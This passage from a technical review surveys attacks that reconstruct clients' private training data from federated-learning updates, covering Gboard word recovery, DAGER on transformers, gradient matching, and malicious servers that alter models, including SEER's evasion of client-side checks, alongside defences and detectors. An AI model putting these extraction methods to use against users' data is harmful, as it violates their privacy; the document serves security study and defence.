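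The attack also requires that the network begin with a fully connected ReLU layer and train with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, and that the client send the gradient from a single FedSGD step. It does not yet cover FedAvg or convolutional first layers, which excludes most image models and the usual phone federation. It fits better with a few hospitals training a small network on tables of measurements, if they choose FedSGD. A server that tampered with the first layer's biases recovered over 90% of batches of several hundred records on many of the datasets.

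Some records are much more exposed than others. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17 records in the first pass, then 18, 13, 10 and 3 in later passes, and stalled at a total of 61. It first recovered unusual images, darker than the rest, because they activated neurons that few other images did. It did not recover most of the ordinary images. In a hospital, the first records recovered would presumably be those of patients with unusual results.

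### A limit that applied to one kind of attack

Before this attack, there was already a proven limit on attacks that rely only on isolating records, a 2025 theorem by Diana and colleagues that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite. If each record in the batch is a point in space, such an attack can recover at most as many records as there are corners (vertices) on the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

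A neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can fire on exactly one record in a batch only if that record is a corner of the smallest convex shape containing the batch. When each record has only a few numbers, most records in a large batch lie inside this shape. For records of three numbers drawn from a bell curve, the number of corners grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the batch size.

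If the training records are three heart-rate readings, 60, 72 and 93, a neuron with a single input can isolate the 60 or the 93 but not the 72, because it fires on everything above a threshold or everything below it. The theorem therefore limits recovery to two of the three records. But once the server subtracts the 93's contribution to the update, the 72 is the highest remaining reading, and a neuron that fires above 70 isolates it.

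The theorem is still correct because it covers only attacks that stop at isolated records. SPEAR already fell outside it, since it works on mixtures. A client that had treated the ceiling as a privacy guarantee would have been assuming that the server would use one particular method. Differential privacy does not need that assumption.

### Words typed on a phone keyboard

Language models leak more directly because some of their parameters belong to individual words. At the input, a table holds a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in the model's dictionary. Only the rows for words in the text affect the input, so only these rows receive a gradient through it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, FILM, that infers words directly from these rows.

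At the output, the model gives every word in the dictionary a probability of coming next, and each word often has its own bias. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of word $k$'s bias over a text of $T$ words is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_{t,k}-y_{t,k}\bigr),$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the model gave word $k$ at position $t$, and $y_{t,k}$ is 1 if the user typed it there and 0 otherwise. For a word the user never typed, every term is positive. For a word typed once, one term is close to −1 and the others are usually tiny, so the sum is negative. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so it raises the biases of the typed words and lowers all the others. The server only has to look at the signs.

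Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tried this on Gboard's next-word model, which they extracted from the app. The model is a small recurrent network with a dictionary of 9,502 words. Without access to real users' updates, they trained the model on a public collection of American text messages and attacked the resulting updates as the server could. In their simplest example, the client's data was the sentence "learning online is not so private". Of the 9,502 output biases, only the six for the words in that sentence moved in the direction that marks a typed word.

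In tests on sets of 16 to 256 four-word messages, word recovery stayed accurate whether the client took a single step or trained for up to 1,000 passes. Splitting the data into smaller batches made no difference.

The attack used the client's own trained model to put the recovered words in order. Starting from each recovered word, the model repeatedly predicted the next word, restricted to the recovered list, until it had produced a sentence. The sentences were then ranked by how much more likely each was under the model the client returned than under the one the server had sent out. The ordering was more accurate after longer local training, because the model had memorised more of the messages. When a client took only one training step, scaling up the change to the model sometimes gave good sentences too.

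Adding noise on the phone gave limited protection. In one test with noise in every training step, the list of recovered words grew to about 600, of which only about 300 were real. But the model's parameters for the real words had changed the most, so a simple cutoff removed most of the false words. Noise added once to the finished model defeated the attack when its standard deviation reached 0.01, about ten times the highest level that Suliman and Leith said researchers typically consider.

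The attack can't recover words outside the model's dictionary, including many names and much slang, because the model replaces them all with a single "unknown" marker. It also assumes that the server sees one phone's update by itself. As far as Suliman and Leith knew, Gboard did not use secure aggregation at the time.

A recovered message does more harm if the server knows who wrote it. The ideal phone federation in Section 1 hides the writer's identity from the server. In *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (2023), Suliman, Leith and Halimi intercepted an Android phone's traffic and found that Gboard sent logs of its federated training to Google, together with the phone's Android ID. This shows that Google could have linked training sessions to a device, but not that it did so.

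The same three researchers ran the word attack on the combined update of many clients and found that its success depended heavily on the output bias. Adding clients reduced the number of words recovered when the model had no output bias, but gave almost no extra protection when it had one. A user comparing the two versions of the keyboard could not have told them apart.

Google later announced, in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), that all of Gboard's next-word neural models now had differential privacy guarantees and that future launches would require them. The models had the same architecture as the one Suliman and Leith attacked. These guarantees do not stop the attack, because the server itself adds the noise. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates, but Google had used it for only two of its more than twenty models.

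*Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a way to find new words for the dictionary using differential privacy and secure hardware whose processing outsiders can verify. Google's newer Gboard system replaces uploading updates altogether.

### Whole texts from transformers

Today's large language models are transformers, which are far bigger than Gboard's model and process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) recovered whole batches of text exactly from the gradients of such models, without using the gradients of the embedding table.

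Their attack relies on the same matrix product as SPEAR. In a transformer's first attention layer, the gradient of one weight matrix is the product of the input embeddings and a matrix of sensitivities. If the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions, the columns of this gradient span only a lower-dimensional subspace of the embedding space, and the embedding of every token in the batch lies in that subspace. An unrelated vector would almost never lie in it by chance.

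The server can test every possible token because text draws on a fixed list, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whereas the possible photographs are endless. The server computes the embedding of each token at each position and keeps those that lie in the slice. It then applies the same test at the second layer to put the tokens in order. In GPT-2 and most modern chatbots, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the server can build a sentence one token at a time and discard a partial sentence as soon as it fails the test.

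In one case with GPT-2 and 32 sentences, the first test cut 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second narrowed those to the correct 32. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the attack recovered at least 98% of the words in batches of 128 short texts, but took over two hours per batch. With GPT-2, whose embeddings have only 768 numbers, the attack failed on larger batches, recovering about 3% of the words from 64 film reviews. A bigger model can therefore leak more, because its larger embedding space has room for more tokens before the slice fills it.

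The attack still worked well under FedAvg, recovering 95% of the words after ten passes over 16 film reviews in batches of four. It did worse on BERT, a transformer in which every position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. From batches of eight film reviews, it recovered 37% of the words with BERT and essentially all of them with GPT-2.

Later attacks have tried to reduce the computation required. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, report that DAGER needs a prohibitive amount of computation for long texts and large batches, and that SOMP reconstructs text better than earlier attacks in those conditions. According to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), SOMP uses a language model to propose likely sentences, then selects the few whose gradients best explain the total gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion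 Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) covers training where parts of the gradient are missing, and argues that researchers have underestimated the threat to language models.

Most of these results assume that the client trains all of the model's parameters, but organisations often adapt large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains only pairs of thin matrices alongside them. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions their gradients can have. At a rank of 256, DAGER, the attack by Petrov and colleagues, still recovered about 94% to 95% of the words. But *MineGrad* (2026) reports that DAGER degrades badly once the rank falls below the length of the text, which was 16 tokens in its test. The attack in *MineGrad* is designed for these low ranks. At a rank of 4, it recovers four tokens from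 each layer's gradients, and it can combine several layers to recover more.

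## Recovery by gradient matching, and when it fails

The exact attacks can't recover a whole picture from most image models, because these models begin with convolutions rather than a fully connected layer. The server can instead use *gradient matching*. It makes up a record, computes the update that record would have produced, and adjusts the record until its update matches the one the client sent.

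### Guessing the data and correcting the guess

The heart-rate phone with a single reading started from 70, used a learning rate of 0.1 and sent an update of +2.3. If the server guesses a reading of 80, it gets an update of +1.0, which is too small, so it raises its guess. A guess of 93 gives +2.3, which matches. The server only has to run the client's training itself and doesn't need a formula for working backwards.

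A wrong guess can also match the update. The phone with readings of 93, 60 and 72 sent +0.5, and three readings of 75 would have produced the same update. In a network with millions of parameters, a guess must match many more values, so fewer wrong guesses match them all, but a large batch of detailed images makes the update ambiguous again.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that the method worked on deep networks. Let $g^*$ be the gradient the client sent, and $g(x,y)$ the gradient that a guessed image $x$ with a guessed label $y$ would produce on the same model. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels and the label to reduce

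$$\|g(x,y)-g^*\|^2 .$$

The recovered images were almost identical to the originals when the images were small, but the test conditions favored the attack. Adjusting pixels in this way requires differentiating a gradient, which works poorly with ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth function. They also tested networks that still had random initial parameters.

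Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, moved to realistic networks and changed how the server measures the mismatch. A gradient has a length and a direction. The length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the image, and it shrinks as training goes on. The direction carries much more information about the image itself, so they compared only directions and searched for the image $x$ that minimises

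$$1-\cos\theta(x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x),\qquad\text{with}\quad \cos\theta(x)=\frac{g^*\cdot g(x)}{\|g^*\|\,\|g(x)\|}.$$

$\theta(x)$ is the angle between the two gradients, and $1-\cos\theta(x)$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a photograph and high for static, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The objective no longer includes the label because the server can usually work it out beforehand. For a single image, the gradient of the final layer's biases is negative only for the true class, which is the same sign test that revealed words typed on a phone.

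Geiping and colleagues tested which of their changes mattered, using ten small photographs and a trained ResNet-18, a common image network. They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where 20 decibels means a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the brightness range and 10 decibels about a third. The full attack scored 20.1 decibels, compared with 15.1 when it used the older distance and 5.1 when it used the older search algorithm. Removing the smoothness term barely changed the result (20.0).

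The attack recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network, but the quality varied greatly between photographs. It reconstructed two pictures of a fish clearly but revealed almost nothing of a black swan. In a batch of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a viewer could make out the objects in the best five. Geiping and colleagues concluded that "provable differential privacy remains the only way to guarantee security".

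### What a generative model adds

The smoothness term gives the search a little outside knowledge, namely that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. A generative model supplies far more. It is a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The server searches over codes instead of pixels:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_{z}\; d\bigl(g(G(z)),\,g^*\bigr),$$

where $d$ is any measure of distance between gradients. There are far fewer numbers to find, and every candidate looks like a real picture. Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Some let the client's gradient steer that process from the start, whereas *GUIDE* (2025) uses a diffusion model to clean up the output of an ordinary matching attack.

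It is hard to tell how much of the reconstructed image came from the client. A generator trained on faces will return a face even if the update contains very little information, and that face may belong to nobody in the training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that searching only over the generator's latent codes produced visually high-quality images that resembled the originals in content but did not reproduce them.

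*SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that used an image generator trained on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection. When the attacker reconstructed photographs of clocks, the outlines were recovered but the time on the dial was wrong. Reconstructions also lost numbers and text, which are often the private part of a picture. Quality dropped sharply when the client's images were of a kind the generator had not seen, such as guitars drawn as cartoons.

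In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) separated the gradient's contribution from that of the starting point. They started the search from the client's true image mixed with a known amount of noise, a better starting point than any generator could provide. With Swin-T and SwinV2-T, two image networks adapted to small pictures, the attack recovered the image from any starting point, even pure noise. With three other networks, the result was only as good as the starting point, so the gradient contributed little.

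Under differential privacy, only the part of a reconstruction that depends on the client's data counts as a leak. A convincing picture can therefore make the update seem to reveal more than it did. A blurred picture can still be enough for the server to tell which of a few known patients it shows.

### Why several local steps make matching harder

A FedAvg update adds up the gradients of several local steps. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, write the relation for $T$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$ as

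$$\frac{w_0-w_T}{\eta T}=\frac1T\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g_\tau ,$$

where $g_\tau$ is the gradient on the batch used at step $\tau$, computed on the model as it stood at that step. The server can calculate the left side. It doesn't know the models in between, or which records went into which batch. If it treats the left side as one gradient computed at $w_0$, then even the client's true data will not match.

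One remedy is to replay the whole local training on the guessed data and compare the end results. This takes longer with each added step, and the server must know the client's settings. Geiping and colleagues did this for a client that trained on a single image, and 100 local steps did not reduce the quality. Du and colleagues got much worse results with several images. They measured quality with LPIPS, a perceptual distance where lower means closer to the original, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For a client with four small photographs, a matching attack scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. When the client split its data into mini-batches, the attacks also failed after a handful of batches, even when the attacker knew the training settings.

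Du and colleagues class those settings as something a server typically lacks, although in standard FedAvg the server sends them out itself.

Xia and colleagues' attack tries to recover images without replaying the training. It looks for two stand-in models near the line between $w_0$ and $w_T$, averages the gradients that the guessed images produce at both, and adjusts the stand-ins along with the images. Against a client that held 50 small colour photographs and took 250 local steps, it scored 23.9 decibels, compared with 12.0 for the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues applied directly to the update. The LPIPS distance was 0.21 for these photographs and 0.054 for handwritten characters. By the cutoff that Du and colleagues used, the photographs would count as unrecognisable and the handwriting as recognisable, although scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. The tests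 used small networks with random initial parameters and assumed that the server knew every label. They show that 250 steps do not by themselves stop the attack, but a phone or hospital training a large, partly trained model is a harder target.

### The case that the practical risk is small

Du and colleagues call matching attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", and local steps are only part of their argument. They tested batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32 to 512 pixels square, and the attacks did well only with fewer than about 30 images and below about 64 pixels square. They also attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found that the danger was mostly in the early rounds. For VGG-11, the reconstructions were useless after about round 15.

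The architecture mattered too. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, and cutting even one made the attack noticeably less effective. Rounding each number in the gradient to two bits before upload defeated the strongest attacks tested and reduced accuracy by at most five percentage points in one test. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks.

They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient, which limits how certain the server can be. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so a batch of 78 has more numbers than ResNet-18 has parameters (roughly 11.7 million). But the theorem only guarantees that another batch exists. That batch might be meaningless static, which a server could rule out at once, or it might differ from the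 real one too slightly for anyone to see.

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) also found that none of nine published attacks, eight of them by the server, could effectively recover clients' private data when clients trained on batches over several local steps. The best-performing attack required the server to insert extra layers into the model, which badly damaged training.

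Guo and colleagues sorted the attacks into three families and rated how practical each one is:

| Family | What the server needs | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based (matching pixels) | Nothing beyond the update and the model | Most practical, but weak results |
| Generation-based | A trained generator, a similar dataset, or a network with a particular smooth activation | Too many dependencies to pose much threat |
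| Analytics-based (solving equations) | A malicious server that alters the model | Strong results, but clients can detect it |

They also derived an upper limit on the error of a matching attack that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution, so quadrupling the batch doubles that part of the limit. This growth fits their experiments, but an upper limit on the attacker's error doesn't protect clients, who would need a guarantee that the error stays above some minimum. The proof also assumes that the function the attacker minimizes has a single lowest point and no other dips, which is rarely true of deep networks. They advise clients to use large batches, several local steps and complicated networks, and to inspect the model for tampering. They say that people who follow this advice needn't worry about "current" attacks.

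These studies make a good case that many published attacks relied on tiny images, untrained networks or information the server might not have. Early training is still unsafe, though, because a server that stores updates can attack the rounds whose updates leaked most. Two-bit rounding has worked as a defense, but so did dropout until someone designed an attack that accounted for it.

### Tests on modern networks with one image

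Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker nearly ideal conditions. The client trained on one image for one step, the server knew the label, and dropout was off. The researchers wanted to know whether an attack that failed under these conditions was badly tuned or whether the gradient contained no signal it could use.

For this they built a probe that needs the client's real image, so it is useful to researchers but not to attackers. The probe draws a straight path from random noise to the real image. At each point along the path, it measures how much the mismatch between gradients falls after a small step towards the image, and compares this with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often reduces the mismatch more, the mismatch does not guide a search from noise towards the real image. The score is the share of trials in which a random step did better, from 0 (the gradient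 points clearly to the image) to 1 (it gives no useful direction).

The researchers applied it to three object detectors, networks that find and label things in a picture, such as pedestrians in a street. When clients computed their updates in training mode, the shares were 0.97 for YOLOv8-nano, 0.88 for RetinaNet and 0.91 for DETR. Full attacks on all three produced noise or a faint wash of colour.

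Normalisation explains part of this result. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard average and spread. In training mode, these layers compute the average and spread from the client's current images. This makes the gradient depend on the image in a more complicated way, so the search is harder. In inference mode, the layers use fixed values stored in the model, so the rescaling involves only multiplication and addition. When Valadi and colleagues had clients compute their updates in inference mode, the probe's figure for YOLOv8-nano fell from 0.97 to 0.00 and the attack recovered faint but visible structure. The figure for RetinaNet, which developers usually fine-tune with these values fixed, fell to 0.68, and the model still resisted the attack. The figure for DETR, which behaves identically in both modes, stayed at 0.91.

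The YOLOv8-nano attack worked only in double-precision arithmetic. With the usual single precision, rounding error obscured the tiny differences that guided the search, and the output was a uniform image. Testing only in single precision would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model was safe.

Training mode can also leak information, because clients often send back the layers' stored averages with the update. Each new stored value is typically 90% the old value and 10% the average for the client's own batch. If the server sent out 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch average was $10\times2.3-9\times2.0=5.0$. Valadi and colleagues used these recovered values to strengthen their attack. On batches of 16 small photographs, it succeeded against a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution. It failed against the version that normalises afterwards, though that version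 was vulnerable in inference mode.

They then attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet at full size, again with a single image. The results for all eight networks, with clients in training mode, were:

| Network | Task | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR | Object detection | Noise or weak overall colour |
| Swin-T | Classification | Coarse shapes and colours, partly recognisable |
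| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | Classification | Weak overall colour, no objects |
| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | Classification | Almost entirely noise |

When the client trained on two images instead of one, the Swin-T reconstruction also degraded to noise. Valadi and colleagues concluded that this kind of reconstruction is unlikely for modern image networks in their standard configurations. They consider the question practical because a Swedish hospital project ended after a regulator raised the possibility of such attacks in its review.

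The evidence is more limited for the classifiers than for the detectors. All five classifiers shared a single target photograph, chosen from five candidates because it leaked most from Swin-T, and another photograph might have leaked more from another network. The probe didn't help at this image size because it returned 0 for every network, including those that resisted the attack.

### What those tests leave out

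Valadi and colleagues excluded malicious servers and learned priors from their study, and they say their conclusions may not carry over to other kinds of data. They acknowledge that an earlier attack, GradViT, reconstructed full-size photographs from the gradients of vision transformers, which include ViT-B/16, with the help of a prior learned by a second, pretrained network. They also warn against applying their findings to common medical-imaging systems, which often use small networks and low-resolution images like the ones they found vulnerable. For text, DAGER had already recovered whole batches exactly, and researchers are still developing new attacks on transformers by honest-but-curious servers, such as *TIGER* (2026).

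The server can still learn about a picture it fails to reconstruct. Most image classifiers end in a fully connected layer, and Geiping and colleagues proved that, for a single record, the server can calculate that layer's input from its gradients. The server can therefore usually obtain the exact features the network used to classify the picture.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA's low-rank adapters. LoRA trains so few parameters that different arrangements of the same image patches can produce nearly the same update, so attacks often return scrambled pictures. This attack adds trainable positional embeddings, which encode where each patch belongs, to the transformer's layers so that the client's update contains information about the layout. It combines this with a generator trained on similar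 images.

With one image and one training step, PSNR rose from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels on small photographs, from 11.7 to 19.5 on faces, and from 9.0 to 20.8 on cars. The face reconstructions were good enough to identify the person. The improvement was still large with a batch of four but smaller with batches of 16 and 32. When each client trained on 16 images over several steps, the attack reached only about 13 decibels. Adding strong noise to the gradients stopped the attack, while clipping had little effect.

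Whether this server counts as honest-but-curious is debatable. Badiya and colleagues say it does, because the server announces the architecture before training begins and the extra parameters improve the model's accuracy. Geiping and colleagues did not allow an honest-but-curious server to change the architecture to suit its attack. A client that receives the model cannot tell whether the parameters are there for accuracy or for an attack, as with the evening correction in the heart-rate app.

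### Why exact recovery still works on other networks

A fully connected first layer gives the server much more information about an input image than a convolutional one does. For a photograph 224 pixels square, the weight gradient of a single neuron in a fully connected first layer has 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph itself. A convolution slides small filters over the picture. A typical convolutional first layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels has only 1,728 weights, and the gradient of each one sums contributions from tens of thousands of positions. The server cannot reconstruct the picture from these sums alone by division or subtraction.

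Local steps and batch size also affect the two methods differently. SPEAR still worked after 80 local steps, whereas gradient matching has to estimate the intermediate models, which the server doesn't see, and its errors build up. Larger batches weaken both methods, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi still recovered at least 94% of the photographs in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from a fully connected network. When Valadi and colleagues attacked Swin-T by gradient matching, adding a second photograph to the batch was enough to prevent recovery of the first.

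The sceptical surveys mostly leave out exact recovery by an honest server. Guo and colleagues define their analytics-based family as attacks by a malicious server. Du and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, without tampering, equation-solving could recover only a single image from a shallow network, although SPEAR had recovered batches of 20 in 2024. Even if the surveys are right to doubt gradient matching, clients that train small fully connected networks are still exposed to exact recovery.

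## A server that alters the model it sends out

An honest-but-curious server has to work with the model that training has produced. If many records activate each neuron, or the network begins with a convolution, the server may be unable to separate the records in the update. A malicious server can change the model before sending it out, and the client will train on the altered version because the protocol requires it to train on whatever model it receives.

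Suppose the heart-rate phone holds readings of 93, 60 and 72, and its model includes a ReLU neuron that adds a bias of −50 to each reading. All three readings make the neuron fire, so dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the server a mixture of them. If the server sets the bias to −85 instead, only the 93 makes the neuron fire, and the division gives exactly 93. A second neuron with a bias of −65 fires on both the 72 and the 93. If the server has made the two neurons affect the prediction equally, it can subtract the first neuron's gradients from the second's and divide again to recover the 72.

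A phone's update depends on its data and on the model's parameters. The server sets the parameters, so it in effect chooses which function of the data the phone computes, even when the phone's code and data stay the same. A formal guarantee against a malicious server would have to hold for every set of parameters the server could send. Plain federated learning has no guarantee even for honestly trained parameters. Large batches, convolutional layers and late-stage training weakened many of the attacks by servers that left the model unaltered, but a malicious server can undo much of that practical protection.

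### The first crafted models

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) added a small module near the network's input. Every neuron in the module's first layer has the same weights but a different bias, so each one might fire on images brighter than its threshold. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves only the images whose brightness falls between the two thresholds. If there is only one such image, the server gets an exact copy of it, even from a large batch.

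*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the server keeps the model's architecture but rescales some of its weights, called "trap weights", so that each neuron fires on very few records. The server exactly recovered more than half of the pictures from batches of 100 ImageNet photographs. From batches of 100 film reviews, it recovered more than 65%. It needed a small sample of similar data to set the weights.

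Boenisch and colleagues also pointed out that the server chooses who takes part in each round, so it can send the altered model to one client, once, and the real model to everyone else. The global model still trains well, and the other clients see nothing unusual.

Wen and colleagues (2022) instead alter the final layer, setting most of its weights to zero so that one record dominates the update. The average gradient of a large batch is then nearly that record's gradient, from which the server can reconstruct the record by gradient matching.

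Boenisch and colleagues set the filters of a convolutional network to pass the picture unchanged to the fully connected layer at the end. But Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, calculated that this requires changing about 98% of the weights in ResNet-18, and noted that such networks still discard pixels along the way.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can reconstruct images even when they do not reach the fully connected layer intact. The server alters the model's weights so that it can recover the layer's input for each image, then searches for the most compressible image that would have produced that input. Natural images are highly compressible, which narrows the search. The attack does not change the model's architecture, and it outperformed earlier attacks on both convolutional and fully connected networks.

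### Closing in on each record with parallel planes

A server that isolates records this way often can't tell whether it has succeeded. In the three-patient example, dividing a mixed gradient gave a pulse of 97.3, a temperature of 38.3 and a breathing rate of 20.7. No patient had those readings, but they are plausible for someone with a fever. A person can usually see when a reconstructed photograph is a blend of two others, but can't spot a blend by looking at a row of plausible numbers.

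*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack that lets the server identify which of its results are real records. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. The boundaries beyond which the neurons fire are then parallel planes, which cut the space of records into slices.

It also sets the weights of the later layers, for example by making them all positive, so that every later neuron always fires. Each first-layer neuron $i$ then has a constant effect $g_i$ on the model's output, whatever the record, and the server can calculate it. Dividing by this constant puts the neurons on the same scale:

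$$\frac{1}{g_i}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{j\in A_i} r_j\,x_j .$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of records on which neuron $i$ fires, and $r_j$ is how fast the loss changes as the model's output for record $x_j$ rises. The formula again leaves out the division by batch size. Subtracting the values for two neighbouring planes cancels the terms for every record beyond both and leaves the *slice vector*, the sum of $r_j x_j$ over the records between the planes.

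An empty slice gives a vector of zeros, and the server stops searching there. If a slice holds one record, the same subtraction on the bias gradients gives that record's $r_j$, and dividing the vector by $r_j$ gives the record. If a slice holds several records, the division gives a mixture of them. To tell a record from a mixture, the server sends the client another altered model, with more planes inside the slice and new random weights in the final layer. The new weights change every $r_j$.

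For example, suppose the planes cut by pulse alone, and the slice from 70 to 100 contains the patients with readings (93, 38, 20) and (80, 37, 18). If their $r_j$ values are 0.2 and 0.1, the slice vector is (26.6, 11.3, 5.8). In the next round the server adds a plane at 85, and the new final layer changes the two values to 0.3 and 0.4. The upper half gives (27.9, 11.4, 6.0) and the lower half (32.0, 14.8, 7.2). Two thirds of the upper vector plus a quarter of the lower one equals the old vector exactly, so each half must hold a single record. Dividing the upper vector by 0.3 gives the first patient's readings, 93, 38 and 20.

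If the server had added the plane at 75 instead, both patients would have stayed in the same part, with a slice vector of (59.9, 26.2, 13.2). This is not a multiple of the old vector, because the two patients' values changed by different factors. The server would know that the part still held more than one record and would divide it again.

In general, the old slice vector is a linear combination of the new ones only if every new slice holds at most one record. Diana and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, this test is wrong with probability zero. One assumption is that no record in the slice is a linear combination of the others, which can't hold if the slice contains more records than each record has numbers. The test is therefore reliable only once the planes are close enough together to keep each slice within that limit.

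Once the server has a record's inputs, it searches for the value the model was being trained to predict from them. It tries possible values until one produces a gradient that matches the one it received.

### Results on census records

In the main experiment, one client held 2,048 Californian census records and trained a fully connected network, with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, to predict income. The server recovered all 2,048 records within 11 rounds and certified them at round 12, with no false records. It needed to know only the possible range of each input and did not need a sample of similar data.

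A 2025 attack by the same group also cuts the space with parallel planes, but it keeps halving every occupied slice until it reaches a preset width. Even with the ideal width, which a real attacker wouldn't know, it took 20 rounds. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 real records and about 430 false ones, which the server could not tell apart. When the width was too large, about 8% of its results were still false no matter how long it ran.

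The new attack also recovered a full set of house-sale records and a full set of small photographs. Rounding errors kept it from recovering all of the phone motion-sensor data, even though all the experiments used double-precision arithmetic.

These figures depend on assumptions that many federated systems do not meet. The network must begin with a fully connected ReLU layer, the client must use FedSGD with its whole dataset as one batch, and the server must query the same client about a dozen times while its data stays the same.

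Hospitals or banks that take part in every round could meet the last condition, but phones generally would not. Under the older Gboard setting of one contribution every 144 hours, 12 rounds would take 66 days, and the messages on the phone would probably have changed by then. The single-round attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi avoids this problem. By altering the model's first layer, it recovered 98% of the records in batches of 300 without any sample data.

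Diana and colleagues tested FedAvg in an appendix, with a client holding 1,024 records. Each local step changes the model slightly, so the planes drift and records can end up in different slices. The researchers replaced the exact test with one that tolerates some noise. The table gives the average number of real records the server found after 30 rounds, followed by the number of false ones.

| Passes over the data | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
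|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 / 18 | 803 / 47 | 804 / 182 |
| 2 | 419 / 20 | 647 / 57 | 863 / 116 |
| 3 | 324 / 29 | 521 / 68 | 761 / 136 |
| 5 | 259 / 27 | 403 / 68 | 547 / 138 |

The server did worst after 40 local steps, when it still recovered a quarter of the records. In most settings, fewer than 20% of its results were false. Local training therefore keeps the server from recovering many of the records and from being certain about those it does recover. The learning rate was very small (0.0001), which limits the drift, so clients that take larger steps might leak less data.

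### Would clients notice?

Many altered models look nothing like trained ones. In the census attack, every neuron in the first layer has identical weights, which ordinary training would essentially never produce. Guo and colleagues discounted crafted-model attacks for this kind of reason.

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) makes the fullest argument that an attack can't be both highly effective and well hidden. Clients already have some protection if they build the network from their own copy of the architecture, because common machine-learning software either reports an error or ignores the extra parameters when the server adds a layer. But this checks only the model's structure, so altered weights in a normal structure still load without an error.

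Garov and colleagues proposed a check in which the client divides, for each layer, the size of the largest single-record gradient by the total size of the others. A high ratio means that one record dominates. For example, four records with gradients of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1/3, while sizes of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 3. The attack by Wen and colleagues gives an infinite ratio, and when Garov and colleagues weakened the attack until the ratio looked normal, it no longer recovered anything. However, Wang and Li found that the check misses the module from *Robbing the Fed*. The ratio stayed close to zero, although a plot of the module's weights would show that they were artificial.

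Garov and colleagues then built SEER, an attack designed to pass such checks. It trains the shared model together with a secret decoder that stays on the server. The decoder cancels the contribution of every image except one with a chosen property, such as being the darkest in the batch. No image stands out in the client's gradients, because the separation happens only inside the decoder. SEER could steal an image from batches as large as 512, and its ratios were indistinguishable from those of honest models.

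Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which many newer networks don't use, and that several local training steps would overwrite the server's changes. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and batch normalisation is still used in standard networks such as ResNet. Even without batch normalisation, they calculate that the server would still have about a 37% chance per batch of singling out exactly one image.

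They also designed a detector that runs five training steps on 128 records and looks for sudden jumps in the parameters of vulnerable layers. It took less than a second on a desktop graphics card. Scores for an honest ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000, while the attack by Wen and colleagues raised them to nearly 100 billion. That attack is easy to detect, since the gradient ratio already reveals it.

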